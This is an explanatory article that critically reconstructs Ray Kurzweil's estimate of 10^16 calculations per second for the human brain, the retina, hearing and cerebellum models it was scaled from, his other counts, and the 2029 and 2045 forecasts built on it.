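# Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16 calculations per second for the human brain, and the forecasts built on it

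## What the figure is and what it was used for

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005, chapter 3), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that a computer could do what a human brain does if it had a speed of 10^16 calculations per second (cps), or ten thousand trillion, and a memory of 10^13 bits. That much memory is a little over one terabyte, roughly what a cheap portable disk holds today. Kurzweil went on to forecast that devices the size of a personal computer would have the necessary hardware by about 2020, and that a computer would be able to pass for a human in conversation by the end of the 2020s. He forecast the Singularity, his name for a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability, for 2045.

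### Kurzweil and his book

Kurzweil was an inventor long before he was a forecaster. By the age of 15 he had built a computer and programmed it to compose melodies, according to Lemelson-MIT's *Raymond Kurzweil*, a profile from the prize programme that gave him $500,000 in 2001. He graduated from MIT in 1970 with a degree in computer science and literature, and four years later founded a company whose software could read print in almost any typeface. After talking with a blind man beside him on a plane, he developed the first machine that reads printed pages aloud. The National Science and Technology Medals Foundation's *Ray Kurzweil* dates the machine to 1975. He later developed music synthesizers and commercial speech recognition.

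More recently he has worked on language technology at Google and become chief AI officer of Beyond Imagination, a robotics firm he co-founded (MIT News, *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*, October 2025). Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) introduces him as a futurist, a researcher and an adviser to Subsense, a company that works on linking brains to computers.

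The forecasting began as a business tool. In the 1970s, Kurzweil writes in the prologue, he came to believe that most failed inventions worked in the laboratory but were badly timed. He therefore modelled how fast processors, memory and communications were improving, so that he could design products to suit conditions at the time of their release. In the 1980s he extended the models to 2000, 2010, 2020 and beyond. That work led to *The Age of Intelligent Machines* and *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which preceded the 2005 book. A sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, followed in 2024.

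Kurzweil's 2005 book centres on the claim that information technologies improve exponentially, multiplying by a constant factor in each period, because engineers use each generation of tools to build the next. He calls this the law of accelerating returns. He argues that people tend to miss it because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. In his illustration, the owner of a lake goes on holiday when lily pads cover less than 1 percent of the water. The pads double every few days. After seven doublings, which multiply them by 128, the owner returns to find the lake covered and the fish dead.

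Kurzweil adds that as computers become more cost-effective, industry spends more on improving them, so each doubling takes less time. This is double exponential growth, in which the rate of growth itself grows exponentially.

The word "singularity" is older than the book. In mathematics, it describes how 1/x grows without limit as x approaches zero. Astrophysicists use it for the centre of a black hole. The mathematician John von Neumann applied it to human history in the 1950s, and Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, wrote about a "technological singularity" in 1983. Vinge expected the break to come from machines more intelligent than people, whereas Kurzweil expects people to merge with the machines, partly through microscopic robots in the brain, so that the civilization that follows is still a human one. He expects growth to stay finite but become so steep that it would look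 like a rupture to a person without such enhancements.

### Calculations, instructions and FLOP/s

A calculation per second is a loose unit, meaning one elementary step of computing per second. Engineers long rated computers in instructions per second, where an instruction is a single command to the processor, such as to add two numbers or fetch one from memory. In a note to chapter 3, Kurzweil grants that calculations and instructions differ slightly, but he treats them as equal because his estimates are meant to be accurate only to the nearest power of ten.

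Supercomputer and AI chip speeds are measured in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. A floating-point number is a set of digits with an exponent, as in scientific notation, and an operation is one piece of arithmetic on such numbers, such as a multiplication. Kurzweil also treats FLOP/s as equivalent to cps. IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer, which was nearing completion when the book came out, had a target of 360 trillion FLOP/s, which chapter 3 gives as 3.6 × 10^14 cps. Read the same way, 10^16 cps is 10^16 FLOP/s, about 28 times Blue Gene/L's target speed. Comparing this figure with current hardware is harder, because a chip performs more operations per second when each number has fewer digits. A speed in FLOP/s therefore means little without the precision of the numbers, and a speed in cps doesn't specify that precision.

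An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^16 and 10^19 differ by three orders of magnitude, or a factor of a thousand. Kurzweil offers 10^16 as an order-of-magnitude estimate for the brain, which does not imply that he had ruled out 2 × 10^16 or 5 × 10^15.

In 1968 Kurzweil ran a program on an IBM 360 Model 91, the most powerful computer in New England. It carried out a million (10^6) instructions per second and cost $1,000 an hour to rent. By 2005 a personal computer could do a little over 10^9 calculations per second, a thousand times as many. Kurzweil's estimate for the brain, 10^16, was still about ten million times higher.

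Price-performance, the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys, changed between 1968 and 2005. Kurzweil usually sets the sum at $1,000 and asks how many calculations per second it will buy in a given year. Price-performance rises when chips get faster at the same price or cheaper at the same speed. In 2005, Kurzweil put its doubling time at about one year.

### Two ways to reproduce a brain

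The brain computes with neurons, cells that signal to one another by brief electrical pulses. A pulse travels along the neuron's output fibre, the axon, to a synapse, a junction with another cell, where chemicals usually carry the signal across. The strength of the synapse determines how much the signal affects the receiving cell. Kurzweil uses round figures of 10^11 neurons and 10^14 connections between them. Each neuron performs around 200 transactions per second, which is very slow compared with electronics, but the brain compensates because most of its neurons work at the same time.

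There are two ways to make a machine do what brain tissue does. Neuron-level simulation reproduces the behaviour of individual cells and synapses, and the abilities of the whole emerge from them. In functional simulation, an engineer works out what job a brain region performs, such as locating a sound from the slight delay between one ear and the other, and writes a program that does the job equally well by any convenient method, without simulating the cells.

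Kurzweil uses the pancreas as a comparison. Companies were then testing implantable devices that measure a patient's blood glucose and release insulin to keep it in range. Such a device takes over this function of the pancreas without modeling each insulin-producing cell, and its designers would have no reason to include such a model.

Kurzweil's figure of 10^16 cps is for functional simulation of the brain. He scaled up estimates for small parts of the brain, which gave 10^14 or 10^15 cps for the whole, and then chose a higher number to be safe. He gives about 10^19 cps as an upper bound for neuron-level simulation. He thinks this larger number may be necessary for "uploading", which means copying a particular person's knowledge, skills and personality into a machine. He considers functional simulation enough for human abilities in general, including pattern recognition, intellect and emotional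 intelligence.

Kurzweil uses the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, to judge whether his forecast of human-level AI has come true. A judge holds typed conversations with a person and a machine without knowing which is which, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell them apart. Kurzweil takes a pass as the sign of intelligence "indistinguishable from that of biological humans". In chapter 4, his idea of human-level ability includes music and art, creativity, physical movement through the world and fitting responses to other people's emotions, so a chatbot that fools a few people for a few minutes would not meet his standard.

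### The forecast in four steps

AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts of AI, has reconstructed the arguments for 2029 and 2045 premise by premise in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. The full chain below puts the brain estimate and the price forecast before those premises.

1. A computer needs 10^16 cps to reproduce the functions of a human brain.
2. The price of computing keeps falling, and around 2020 a buyer can get 10^16 cps for $1,000.
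3. Researchers learn how the regions of the brain work and turn that knowledge into software. This takes about a decade longer than the hardware, and by 2029 a computer passes the Turing test.
4. Prices go on falling. By the mid-2040s the computing hardware that the world produces in a single year has a billion times the capacity of all human brains together, and Kurzweil dates the Singularity to 2045.

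Kurzweil used the brain figure most directly to forecast that a $1,000 computer would match the brain's processing speed by 2020. He drew a curve of price-performance over time from the record of past computers, without using neuroscience, and took the year in which the curve reached the brain figure. A higher estimate for the brain would therefore give a later date. He applied the same method to supercomputers, which would reach the figure sooner because they cost far more than $1,000. He expected them to have enough hardware by the end of the 2000s in chapter 1, and early in the following decade in chapter 3. The memory figure matters less to the timetable, because he expected 10^13 bits to be affordable by about 2018, slightly before the processing speed.

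In Kurzweil's forecast for 2029, reaching 10^16 cps is only a precondition. He writes in chapter 4, "The hardware computational capacity is necessary but not sufficient." The machine also needs a suitable program, which he expects to come from reverse engineering the brain. Scientists would scan the brain's regions, model how each one works, and rebuild those functions in software.

In 2005 Kurzweil counted impressive models and simulations for a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He expected a detailed understanding of all of them within two decades, reasoning that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year. That would make effective software models of human intelligence possible by the mid-2020s, a few years before he expected a machine to pass the Turing test. This argument rests on a second exponential trend, in neuroscience, and does not depend on the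 10^16 estimate. An estimate of 10^15 would have brought forward the date for sufficient hardware without changing how fast brain scanning improved.

Kurzweil also uses the figure to date the Singularity to 2045. He multiplies 10^16 cps by ten billion people to get 10^26 cps for all humanity, then compares this total with the computing capacity that the world builds in a year. To forecast that capacity, he extends the price curve two decades further and estimates that the world will spend about $1 trillion a year on computers. The date also depends on how large a multiple of human capacity he requires. By AI Impacts' reconstruction, he expects one year's new hardware to equal all human brains as early as the early 2030s, but he does not count that as the Singularity because human intelligence will not yet have expanded profoundly enough. He places the Singularity in the 2040s, when he expects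 a year's new hardware to have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil leaves software out of this last calculation, as AI Impacts notes. He treats the total hardware capacity as a measure of intelligence, assuming that programs of human ability will exist by then. An error in the brain figure would affect the result, but he expects the effect to be small. He writes in chapter 3 that if the true requirement were a thousand times higher, the Singularity would come only about eight years later, because the price of computing falls so quickly.

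Kurzweil was still giving the same two dates twenty years later. In his description of a lecture he was to give at MIT in October 2025, he wrote that by 2029 "computers will reach human level intelligence and then quickly soar past us" (MIT School of Humanities, Arts, and Social Sciences, *Ray Kurzweil ’70 to deliver Robert A. Muh Award Lecture*). MIT News reported that in the lecture he again put the Singularity in 2045, and described it as the point at which people have fully merged with AI and their intelligence expands a millionfold.

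## How three brain regions were scaled up to 10^16

In chapter 3, Kurzweil started from small brain regions that engineers had already imitated, because nobody can write a program that does everything a brain does and measure how much computing it needs. For each region, he took the speed a program needs to do the region's work, estimated the region's fraction of the brain, and scaled up in proportion. If a program needs 10^11 cps to do the work of one thousandth of the brain, the whole brain should need 10^14 cps.

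He did this for the retina, for the regions that locate sounds, and for the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that coordinates movement. The retina and the sound-locating regions each gave about 10^14 cps, and the cerebellum gave 10^15.

Such a calculation comes out too low if the program does only part of what the tissue does. It can also be too high or too low if the rest of the brain needs less or more computing per gram or per cell than the sample.

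### The retina

The retina is the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye that turns light into signals. Kurzweil took his estimate for the retina from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who had spent decades writing programs that let robots see. Moravec chose the retina because robots have to do a similar job, so he could use it to estimate roughly how many computer instructions match the work of a given amount of nerve tissue.

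Kurzweil cites a calculation based on the retina from Moravec's December 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*. The retina is half a millimetre thick, and most of that thickness captures light. A layer a tenth of a millimetre thick holds circuits that detect edges (boundaries between light and dark) and motion. These circuits cover about a million small patches of the image, each with its own fibre in the optic nerve.

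- A million patches, each making 10 detections a second, make 10^7 detections a second.
- A robot vision program needs 100 instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
- The brain weighs 1,500 grams and the retina's processing layer 0.02 grams, a ratio of 75,000.
- Multiplying 10^9 by 75,000 gives 7.5 × 10^13, which rounds to 10^14.

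The 100 instructions come from Moravec's experience with robot software, not from measurements of the retina. He wrote "at least 100" and assumed efficient code, which makes 1,000 MIPS a minimum. Kurzweil wrote "about one hundred", which turned the minimum into a central estimate. A year later, in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec raised the number to "a few hundred" and called the scaling "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges". Three hundred instructions would give about 2 × 10^14 for the brain, a difference that hardly matters in an estimate this rough.

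A more important question is whether an edge detector does the retina's job. Kurzweil grants in a note that Moravec developed his methods independently of biology, and that their resemblance to the retina was noticed only later. He thinks this is harmless because the calculations achieve the same result. But in chapter 4 he describes work by Frank Werblin and Botond Roska at Berkeley, who found in 2001 that the optic nerve carries ten to twelve separate channels. One group of cells sends only edges, another picks out large areas of uniform colour, and another responds to the background behind a figure. A program that detects edges and motion covers only some of this. The count of 10^7 signals a second could still be about right, since each fibre carries one kind of signal, but nobody had shown that 100 instructions would be enough for every kind.

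The estimate also depends on what sort of program is compared with the brain. Moravec had in mind code that people write by hand for a task they understand. *Parameter vs Synapse?*, a forum post, argues that such code can need much less computation than a system that learns the same task from data, so Moravec's comparison has little value if AI comes from learning. This seems right, if incomplete. Programmers know how to write code that finds edges, but not code that does most of what the rest of the brain does, so a figure based on edge-finding code is probably too low.

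#### Weight or neurons

Moravec scaled from the retina to the whole brain by weight, but he could have scaled by number of neurons instead. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) puts the retina's neurons at about 100 million. The brain has about 10^11, a thousand times as many, so scaling by neurons gives 10^12 cps for the whole brain. That is about a hundredth of the 10^14 cps Kurzweil gives based on the same program and tissue.

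The program uses about 10 instructions per second for each retinal neuron, while the scaled-up total works out to about 1,000 for each neuron in the brain. There are reasons for the higher figure. Most neurons in the retina are light receptors, which Moravec's 0.02 grams leaves out, and many neurons elsewhere are larger, with longer fibres and more synapses. If one counts only the million retinal cells whose fibres form the optic nerve, the ratio to the brain becomes 100,000 and the estimate is again 10^14. Scaling by weight is therefore defensible, but the estimate changes by a factor of about a hundred depending on which cells one counts.

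Moravec wrote that 1,000 instructions per second is probably too few to simulate one real neuron, since a neuron can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. He meant the figure for efficient programs that each replace an assembly of about a thousand neurons.

Moravec offered one independent check, the chess machine Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He estimated that its special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and took the near-even match as support. But nobody has measured that efficiency. If the brain's true figure were 10^16 cps, Kasparov's efficiency would be about one in 3,000, which is no less believable. The comparison might have revealed an estimate that was far too low, but it can't show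 whether 10^14 or 10^16 is closer to the truth.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, re-examined this kind of reasoning for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, after consulting more than 30 experts. He gave less weight to scaling up from a region than to estimating what it takes to model the brain's mechanisms directly. Modelling the mechanisms gave him a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and he thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, given the right software. Kurzweil's 10^16 lies inside that range, but the range owes little to evidence from the retina. Carlsmith's main worry about the retina was that it differs from the rest of the brain, and he also doubted that anyone knew how many FLOP/s it takes to replicate such a region fully. Newer models of retinal neurons, built from deep neural networks, gave numbers above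 his range, but he treated them as even weaker evidence. He also noted that a program that does a region's job shows only that a certain speed is enough, since a more efficient program might need less, and this applies to all three of Kurzweil's regions.

### Locating sounds

The hearing estimate comes from Lloyd Watts, the founder of Audience, a company that modelled human hearing in software. According to Kurzweil, Watts put the computing needed to locate sounds as well as a person does at 10^11 cps. Kurzweil adds that the regions of auditory cortex responsible for this hold "at least 0.1 percent" of the brain's neurons. Scaling from 0.1 percent to the whole brain multiplies 10^11 by a thousand, which gives 10^14 cps.

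Taken literally, the words "at least" make 10^14 cps a maximum, although Kurzweil offers it as a ballpark figure. The larger the region's share of the brain, the smaller the scaling factor. If the true share were 1 percent, the estimate for the whole brain would be only 10^13 cps.

The 0.1 percent figure, which corresponds to 100 million neurons, is open to doubt. *The Auditory System*, lecture slides by Cariani, Oxenham and Tramo for an MIT course on music perception, gives a count of about 10 million for the primary auditory cortex, where sound signals first reach the cortex. That is 0.01 percent of the brain, and using it would raise the estimate to 10^15. The neighbouring auditory areas contain more neurons, so 0.1 percent may be fair for all of them together, but it is harder to defend as a minimum for the part that works out where a sound is coming from.

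A worse problem is that the crucial step, computing the delay between the two ears, happens outside the cortex. In chapter 4 Kurzweil describes Watts's model stage by stage and places the cells that compute this delay in the medial superior olive, a cluster in the brainstem several stages before the cortex. Watts (2012), in *Reverse-Engineering the Human Auditory Pathway*, wrote that by 2003 neuroscientists understood well what the cochlea (the sense organ of the inner ear) and the brainstem do with sound. He credited the understanding of the cortical regions to advances up to 2011. The models that existed when Kurzweil was writing therefore covered mainly the early stages, yet he scaled their computation by the cortex's share of neurons.

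The early stages have far fewer cells. Only about 30,000 fibres lead from each ear into the brain. If a million neurons do the work that Watts modelled, the whole brain has 100,000 times as many, and the estimate becomes 10^16.

#### How much computing did Watts's models use?

Kurzweil gives no reference for the 10^11 figure. Nearby notes cite two of Watts's papers, from 1993 and 2000, and a patent application, which Kurzweil quotes. The patent that followed, Watts's *Computation of multi-sensor time delays* (2004), covers a method for finding the delay between signals at two sensors. The method starts by splitting each signal into frequency channels.

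Watts's accounts suggest that his early models ran on much less computing power than Kurzweil assumed. In *Commercializing Auditory Neuroscience*, Watts (2007) recalled demonstrations in 2001 and 2002 that showed the time differences between the ears in real time. They ran on ordinary personal computers, which had just reached a clock speed of 1 GHz, or a billion cycles per second. Such a machine performs between 10^9 and 10^10 instructions per second, a hundredth to a tenth of the speed in Kurzweil's calculation. Multiplying that by a thousand would give 10^12 to 10^13 for the brain.

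The two figures need not conflict, because a demonstration can fall short of human-level performance. Watts notes that the early computers ran these models "in isolation", one process at a time. Picking one voice out of a noisy room takes several of these processes together, plus further steps to group the sounds, and his figure of 10^11 may have allowed for this extra work. The estimate therefore rests partly on a machine that nobody had built. In 2007 Watts still expected a realistic model of the whole auditory pathway to take until 2015 or 2020, with a large team working on it for a decade.

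Unlike any brain, Audience's product also turned the separated sounds back into a clean audio signal, for use in mobile phones, and worked with ordinary digital numbers instead of nerve pulses. Functional simulation allows any convenient method, so these differences don't rule out using the product, but they make it harder to match parts of the program's computation to particular cells.

Kurzweil says in his notes that he was an adviser to Watts's company, Audience, and that he invested in Moravec's robotics company, Seegrid, and sat on its board. Moravec had published his estimate by 1998 and shown his working, so readers can check it without trusting him or Kurzweil, but the book gives no derivation or reference for Watts's 10^11.

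### The cerebellum

Chapter 3 covers the cerebellum in only a sentence or two. A University of Texas simulation of a region with 10^4 neurons needed about 10^8 cps, or 10^4 cps per neuron. Multiplying by the brain's 10^11 neurons gives 10^15 cps.

Kurzweil cites no paper at that point, but the simulation is almost certainly one he describes in chapter 4, by Javier Medina, Michael Mauk and their colleagues. They published results from it in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2000. It had 10,000 granule cells, 900 Golgi cells, 500 mossy fibre cells, 20 Purkinje cells and 6 nucleus cells, with about 300,000 synapses among them. Granule cells are very small and make up most of the cerebellum's neurons, while Purkinje cells are large and carry most of its output.

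The Texas group tested the model on a standard learning experiment. After a person hears a tone together with a puff of air at the eye one or two hundred times, the tone alone makes the eyelid close. If the tone then comes many times without the puff, the response fades. After the researchers tuned a number of parameters, the simulation reproduced both effects reasonably well. When they removed parts of the simulated network, the results resembled those from rabbits with damage to the same parts. This is good evidence that the model captures something real about how the cerebellum learns, but it covers only one simple reflex. The cerebellum also handles balance, the timing of movements, and skills such as handwriting.

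#### A simulation of neurons after all

Kurzweil says his estimates come from functional simulation, but the Texas model of the cerebellum simulates individual cells. He notes this difference in chapter 4, where he writes that Watts's software, unlike "the cerebellum model", does not reproduce each neuron and connection.

If a cerebellum model that simulates every cell needs only 10^4 cps per neuron, a program that doesn't simulate individual cells might need even less, which would help Kurzweil's case. But the model's cells are much simpler than real ones, especially in their connections. The model has fewer than 30 synapses per neuron, while Kurzweil uses about 1,000 as the average for the brain. A real Purkinje cell receives about 200,000 inputs, mostly from granule cells, and the model has only 10,000 granule cells to supply them.

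Scaling by synapses instead gives about 3 × 10^16 cps, some thirty times Kurzweil's result and above the figure he finally adopted. The model uses 10^8 cps for 300,000 synapses, or about 330 cps per synapse, and the brain has 10^14 synapses. Synapses are arguably the better measure for this kind of model, because a computer simulating a network has to track the signals arriving at each one.

Kurzweil thought it "would not be difficult" to enlarge the Texas simulation, and researchers have since built much larger models. A University of Texas dissertation, *Timing in the cerebellum*, describes one with over a million cells and with connections closer to those in real mammals. The model relied on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once, to run at a practical speed. In *Real-World-Time Simulation of Memory Consolidation in a Large-Scale Cerebellar Model*,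 Gosui and Yamazaki (2016) describe another model with over a million neurons, which ran in real time on four GPUs in one-millisecond steps. They used it to simulate five days of learning in the eye movements that follow a moving scene.

A high-end GPU of that period had a peak speed of several trillion FLOP/s. Four of them had a combined peak of more than 10^13 FLOP/s, or about 10^7 for each simulated neuron, which is a thousand times the Texas figure. At that rate, the whole brain would need about 10^18 FLOP/s. This overstates the need, since programs of this sort rarely come close to a chip's peak speed. Still, the comparison doesn't support the idea that 10^4 cps per neuron is generous.

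#### Most of the neurons, a tenth of the weight

The cerebellum makes up only about a tenth of the brain's weight but, as Kurzweil notes in chapter 4, contains more than half of its neurons. Its wiring repeats the same basic pattern billions of times, so it is fairly safe to scale the Texas model up from a small piece of tissue to the whole cerebellum. That step alone accounts for more than half of the 10^15.

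The rest of the total is less certain. It assumes that a neuron in the cortex needs no more computing than the average cell in the model, and most of the cells in the model are granule cells, the smallest neurons in the brain. Scaling from the cerebellum by weight, as Moravec did from the retina, would give at least 5 × 10^15 calculations per second for the whole brain.

Two of the estimates can also be compared for the cerebellum alone. Moravec's method assigns about 50,000 MIPS to each gram of tissue, which gives about 7.5 × 10^12 cps for the cerebellum's roughly 150 grams. The Texas figures give more than 5 × 10^14 cps, over sixty times as much. The two estimates for the whole brain look closer together than this because they divide the computing between the regions quite differently.

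### Does the agreement count as evidence?

Kurzweil relies on the agreement among these calculations rather than on any one of them. He says that "different ways of making the same estimate provide similar answers", and that this corroborates the approach. But the similarity depends on his scaling the retina by weight and the other two regions by neuron count. The table shows what each estimate becomes under one other reasonable choice.

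| Region | Speed for the region (cps) | Scaled by | Multiplier | Whole brain (cps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 10^9 | weight (Kurzweil's choice) | 75,000 | 10^14 |
| Retina | 10^9 | neurons | 1,000 | 10^12 |
| Sound location | 10^11 | 0.1% of neurons (Kurzweil's choice) | 1,000 | 10^14 |
| Sound location | 10^11 | neurons in the primary auditory cortex | 10,000 | 10^15 |
| Cerebellum | 10^8 | neurons (Kurzweil's choice) | 10 million | 10^15 |
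| Cerebellum | 10^8 | synapses | 330 million | 3 × 10^16 |

Using Kurzweil's figures but scaling all three regions by number of neurons gives 10^12, 10^14 and 10^15 calculations per second. These estimates differ by up to a factor of a thousand, compared with a factor of ten for his own.

Each of the three estimates also assumes that its region is a fair sample of the whole brain, so their agreement can't test that assumption. If the cortex needs a hundred times more computing per neuron than the tissue engineers had managed to imitate, all three estimates are too low but would still agree.

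There is some reason to suspect this, because engineers begin with the parts they can understand. In a passage that Kurzweil quotes in chapter 4, Watts recommends starting at the sensors, where the real system is well understood, and working inwards. The retina and the auditory brainstem lie next to the sensors, and the cerebellum has unusually regular wiring. Kurzweil calls the cerebral cortex the least well understood part of the brain, and credits it with planning, decision making and most conscious thought. None of the three programs was a working model of the cortex, although the hearing estimate does count cortical neurons.

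The rough agreement among the three estimates still makes a gross error in any one of them less likely. Three sets of researchers worked on different tissues for different purposes, so one figure could have implied 10^8 calculations per second for the brain and another 10^22. Even after the reworking in the table, they all fall within a few orders of magnitude of one another. This agreement doesn't establish the answer to the nearest power of ten, which is the precision Kurzweil was aiming at.

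### Why Kurzweil expects a region to need less than its neurons

Many neuroscientists would object that all these programs leave out most of what happens in a neuron. In chapter 4, Kurzweil presents this objection by quoting Anthony Bell, who argues that chemical and electrical processes below the level of the cell affect what the cell does. In Bell's view, anyone who studies these processes honestly has to give up the idea that neurons form a separate level of computing.

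Kurzweil accepts that synapses and neurons are very complicated, but argues that the job they do can still be simple. He mentions an experiment on chickens in which researchers found brainstem neurons that respond to particular delays between the ears. The cells and their networks are irregular, but their function is easy to state and would be easy to program. He also holds that most of a neuron's complexity serves to keep the cell alive, not to process information. Kurzweil (2006) repeated the argument the year after the book came out, writing that the brain's "apparent complexity is much greater than the actual complexity".

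The three region models give Kurzweil some evidence that reproducing a brain region's function takes less computation than simulating its neurons. Moravec's programs find edges without simulating any neurons. The Texas model reproduces a form of learning at 10^4 cps per neuron, whereas Kurzweil's upper bound of 10^19 cps for neuron-level simulation works out to 10^8 cps per neuron. The programs did not need most of the biological detail for the tasks on which researchers tested them.

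He makes the same point with an analogy to the artificial pancreas, which is a good one within limits. The device works because physiologists know exactly what it has to achieve. Nobody can yet specify this for most of the cortex, and an engineer can't leave out the cells until someone has found out what they are for. The device also does only one of the organ's jobs. Most of the tissue in a pancreas makes digestive enzymes, which an insulin pump doesn't replace.

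The analogy supports the claim that reproducing a function can take less computation than reproducing the cells behind it, but it doesn't justify extrapolating from one region to the whole brain. For example, measuring the computation in an insulin pump and scaling it up by weight would not show what it takes to replace a liver.

### The last factor of ten

Kurzweil's estimates ranged from 10^14 to 10^15, but he wrote that he would use "a more conservative figure" of 10^16 because the reverse engineering of the brain was still at an early stage. He did not base this increase on a calculation. The new figure is ten times the cerebellum estimate and a hundred times the other two. It is also close to the 2 × 10^16 that he had published in 1999 using a different method.

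"Conservative" here means less favourable to Kurzweil's own forecast. At his rate of one doubling a year, going from 10^14 to 10^16 delays the forecast by between six and seven years. Awkwardly, the lower figure would also have made Blue Gene/L more than powerful enough for a human brain as soon as it was finished, and Kurzweil remarks that the machine already exceeded his lower estimates.

The margin of a factor of ten or a hundred is large enough to allow for the few hundred instructions in Moravec's later article and the smaller count of neurons in the auditory cortex. It is just large enough for the case in which a million brainstem neurons locate sounds. The cerebellum model scaled by synapses gives a figure three times higher than 10^16, which is close enough for an estimate of this kind. The margin is too small if the shortcuts fail in the cortex and a machine has to simulate its neurons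 in detail, which by Kurzweil's own upper bound could take a thousand times more than 10^16.

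## Other counts: 2 x 10^16 in 1999, 10^19 for neurons, 10^14 in 2024

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil estimated 2 x 10^16 calculations per second, close to his 2005 estimate of 10^16. He multiplied the number of connections in the brain by the number of times per second each one can act, without using any program that imitates a brain region. In 2012 he counted groups of about a hundred neurons instead and got a figure a hundred times lower than 10^16. The table shows these calculations and his 2005 bound for neuron-level simulation. The last column divides each total by the number of neurons it covers.

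| Year | What Kurzweil counted | Calculation | Total (cps) | Per neuron (cps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999, 2001 | connections | 10^11 neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 per second | 2 × 10^16 | 200,000 |
| 2005 | programs for three regions | scaled up to the whole brain, plus a margin | 10^16 | 100,000 |
| 2005 | connections, in more detail | 10^16 signals per second × 1,000 calculations | 10^19 | 100 million |
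| 2012 | pattern recognisers in the neocortex | 300 million recognisers × 100 cycles per second × 3,000 calculations | 10^14 | 3,000 |

### Counting connections

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) multiplied about 10^11 neurons by an average of 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16, or 20 million billion, calculations per second. He described his inputs as conservatively high. The same figure appears in Edge's *The Singularity*, the text of a talk he gave.

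Kurzweil assumed that most of the brain's calculating happens in the connections between neurons, not in the cell bodies. In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), he recounts that von Neumann, writing in the 1950s, worked with 10^10 neurons that each manage about a hundred calculations per second, or 10^12 for the whole brain. Kurzweil's 1999 figure of 2 x 10^16 is 20,000 times higher, and a factor of 1,000 of that comes from treating every connection as a small processor.

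Kurzweil's rate of 200 per second is a maximum. In 2005 he derived it from a reset time of five milliseconds, the interval a connection needs between signals. A connection would reach that rate only if the neuron feeding it fired without a break, and most neurons fire far less often. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s comes from a similar multiplication with slower neurons. He assumed 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, an average of 0.1 to 1 signal per second at each, and 1 to 100 floating-point operations per signal. Kurzweil's 10^16 falls in the upper half of that range because his rate is at least 200 times higher, though he counted only one calculation per signal, the lowest number Carlsmith considered.

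The calculations Kurzweil had in mind in 2001 were also specific to neural networks. His projections from 2000 onwards assumed hardware designed for this arithmetic, preferably with analogue circuits. He expected each calculation on it to cost at most a hundredth of what it would on an ordinary Pentium processor.

### From 10^16 signals to 10^19 calculations

In chapter 3 of the 2005 book, having settled on 10^16 cps for functional simulation, Kurzweil uses the same multiplication to estimate what it might take to upload a particular person. He multiplies 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections and 200 signals per second, and rounds the result down to 10^16. This time he calls the signals "synaptic transactions" and allows about 1,000 calculations for each, meant to capture the complicated way signals interact in the dendrites, the branching fibres on which a neuron receives its inputs. That gives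 10^19 cps.

In the chapter, 10^16 is both the number of calculations per second that a functional program needs and the number of signals per second that the brain's synapses could pass. Kurzweil doesn't derive either from the other. If he had kept his 1999 method and added the new allowance for dendrites, his main figure would have been 10^19.

The 1999 count therefore does little to confirm the 2005 figure, although the two nearly agree. By Kurzweil's later standard, one calculation per signal is a thousand times too few for neuron-level simulation, and a count of synapses doesn't measure what a functional program needs.

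In the main text, Kurzweil presents the allowance of 1,000 calculations as what simulations of neurons show to be necessary, but in a note he calls it "a reasonable upper bound" and adds that most simulations use considerably less. The note mentions two 1987 publications by Christof Koch and Tomaso Poggio, a University of Pennsylvania cell-level model of a small piece of visual cortex, and a message in which Poggio compares a neuron to a chip with thousands of logic gates. Kurzweil doesn't show how the number 1,000 follows from any of these.

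His upper bound of 10^19 holds only for the inputs he chose. In *How to Create a Mind* he gives the brain a quadrillion (10^15) connections, ten times as many as in 2005, which would raise the bound to 10^20. More realistic firing rates would lower the bound by a factor of at least 200.

### A hundred neurons at a time

By 2012 Kurzweil had a theory of the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain where, in his account, people do their thinking. In Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013), an interview about his book, he describes the neocortex as a module of roughly 100 neurons repeated about 300 million times. Each module learns to recognise a pattern, which might be the crossbar of a capital A or irony, and together the modules form a hierarchy.

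Kurzweil estimates that each cycle of a recogniser takes 3,000 calculations. At 100 cycles per second, a recogniser needs 300,000 cps. Multiplying by 300 million recognisers gives 9 × 10^13 cps, which he rounds to 10^14.

The figure of 3,000 comes from Kurzweil's work with hierarchical hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a statistical method for inferring the unseen steps behind a sequence, such as the words behind speech sounds, and a hierarchical one does this at several levels. He calls 3,000 a conservative estimate and writes that most simulations need only a fraction of it.

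Building some 300 million nearly identical modules is easier to imagine than emulating the brain neuron by neuron, which might seem "impossibly daunting", as Fourmilab remarks in a review of the book. The task looks much smaller because the theory leaves out most of the connections between neurons. By Kurzweil's 2005 figures, 100 neurons have about 100,000 connections, while his recogniser has an average of 16, eight leading up the hierarchy and eight down.

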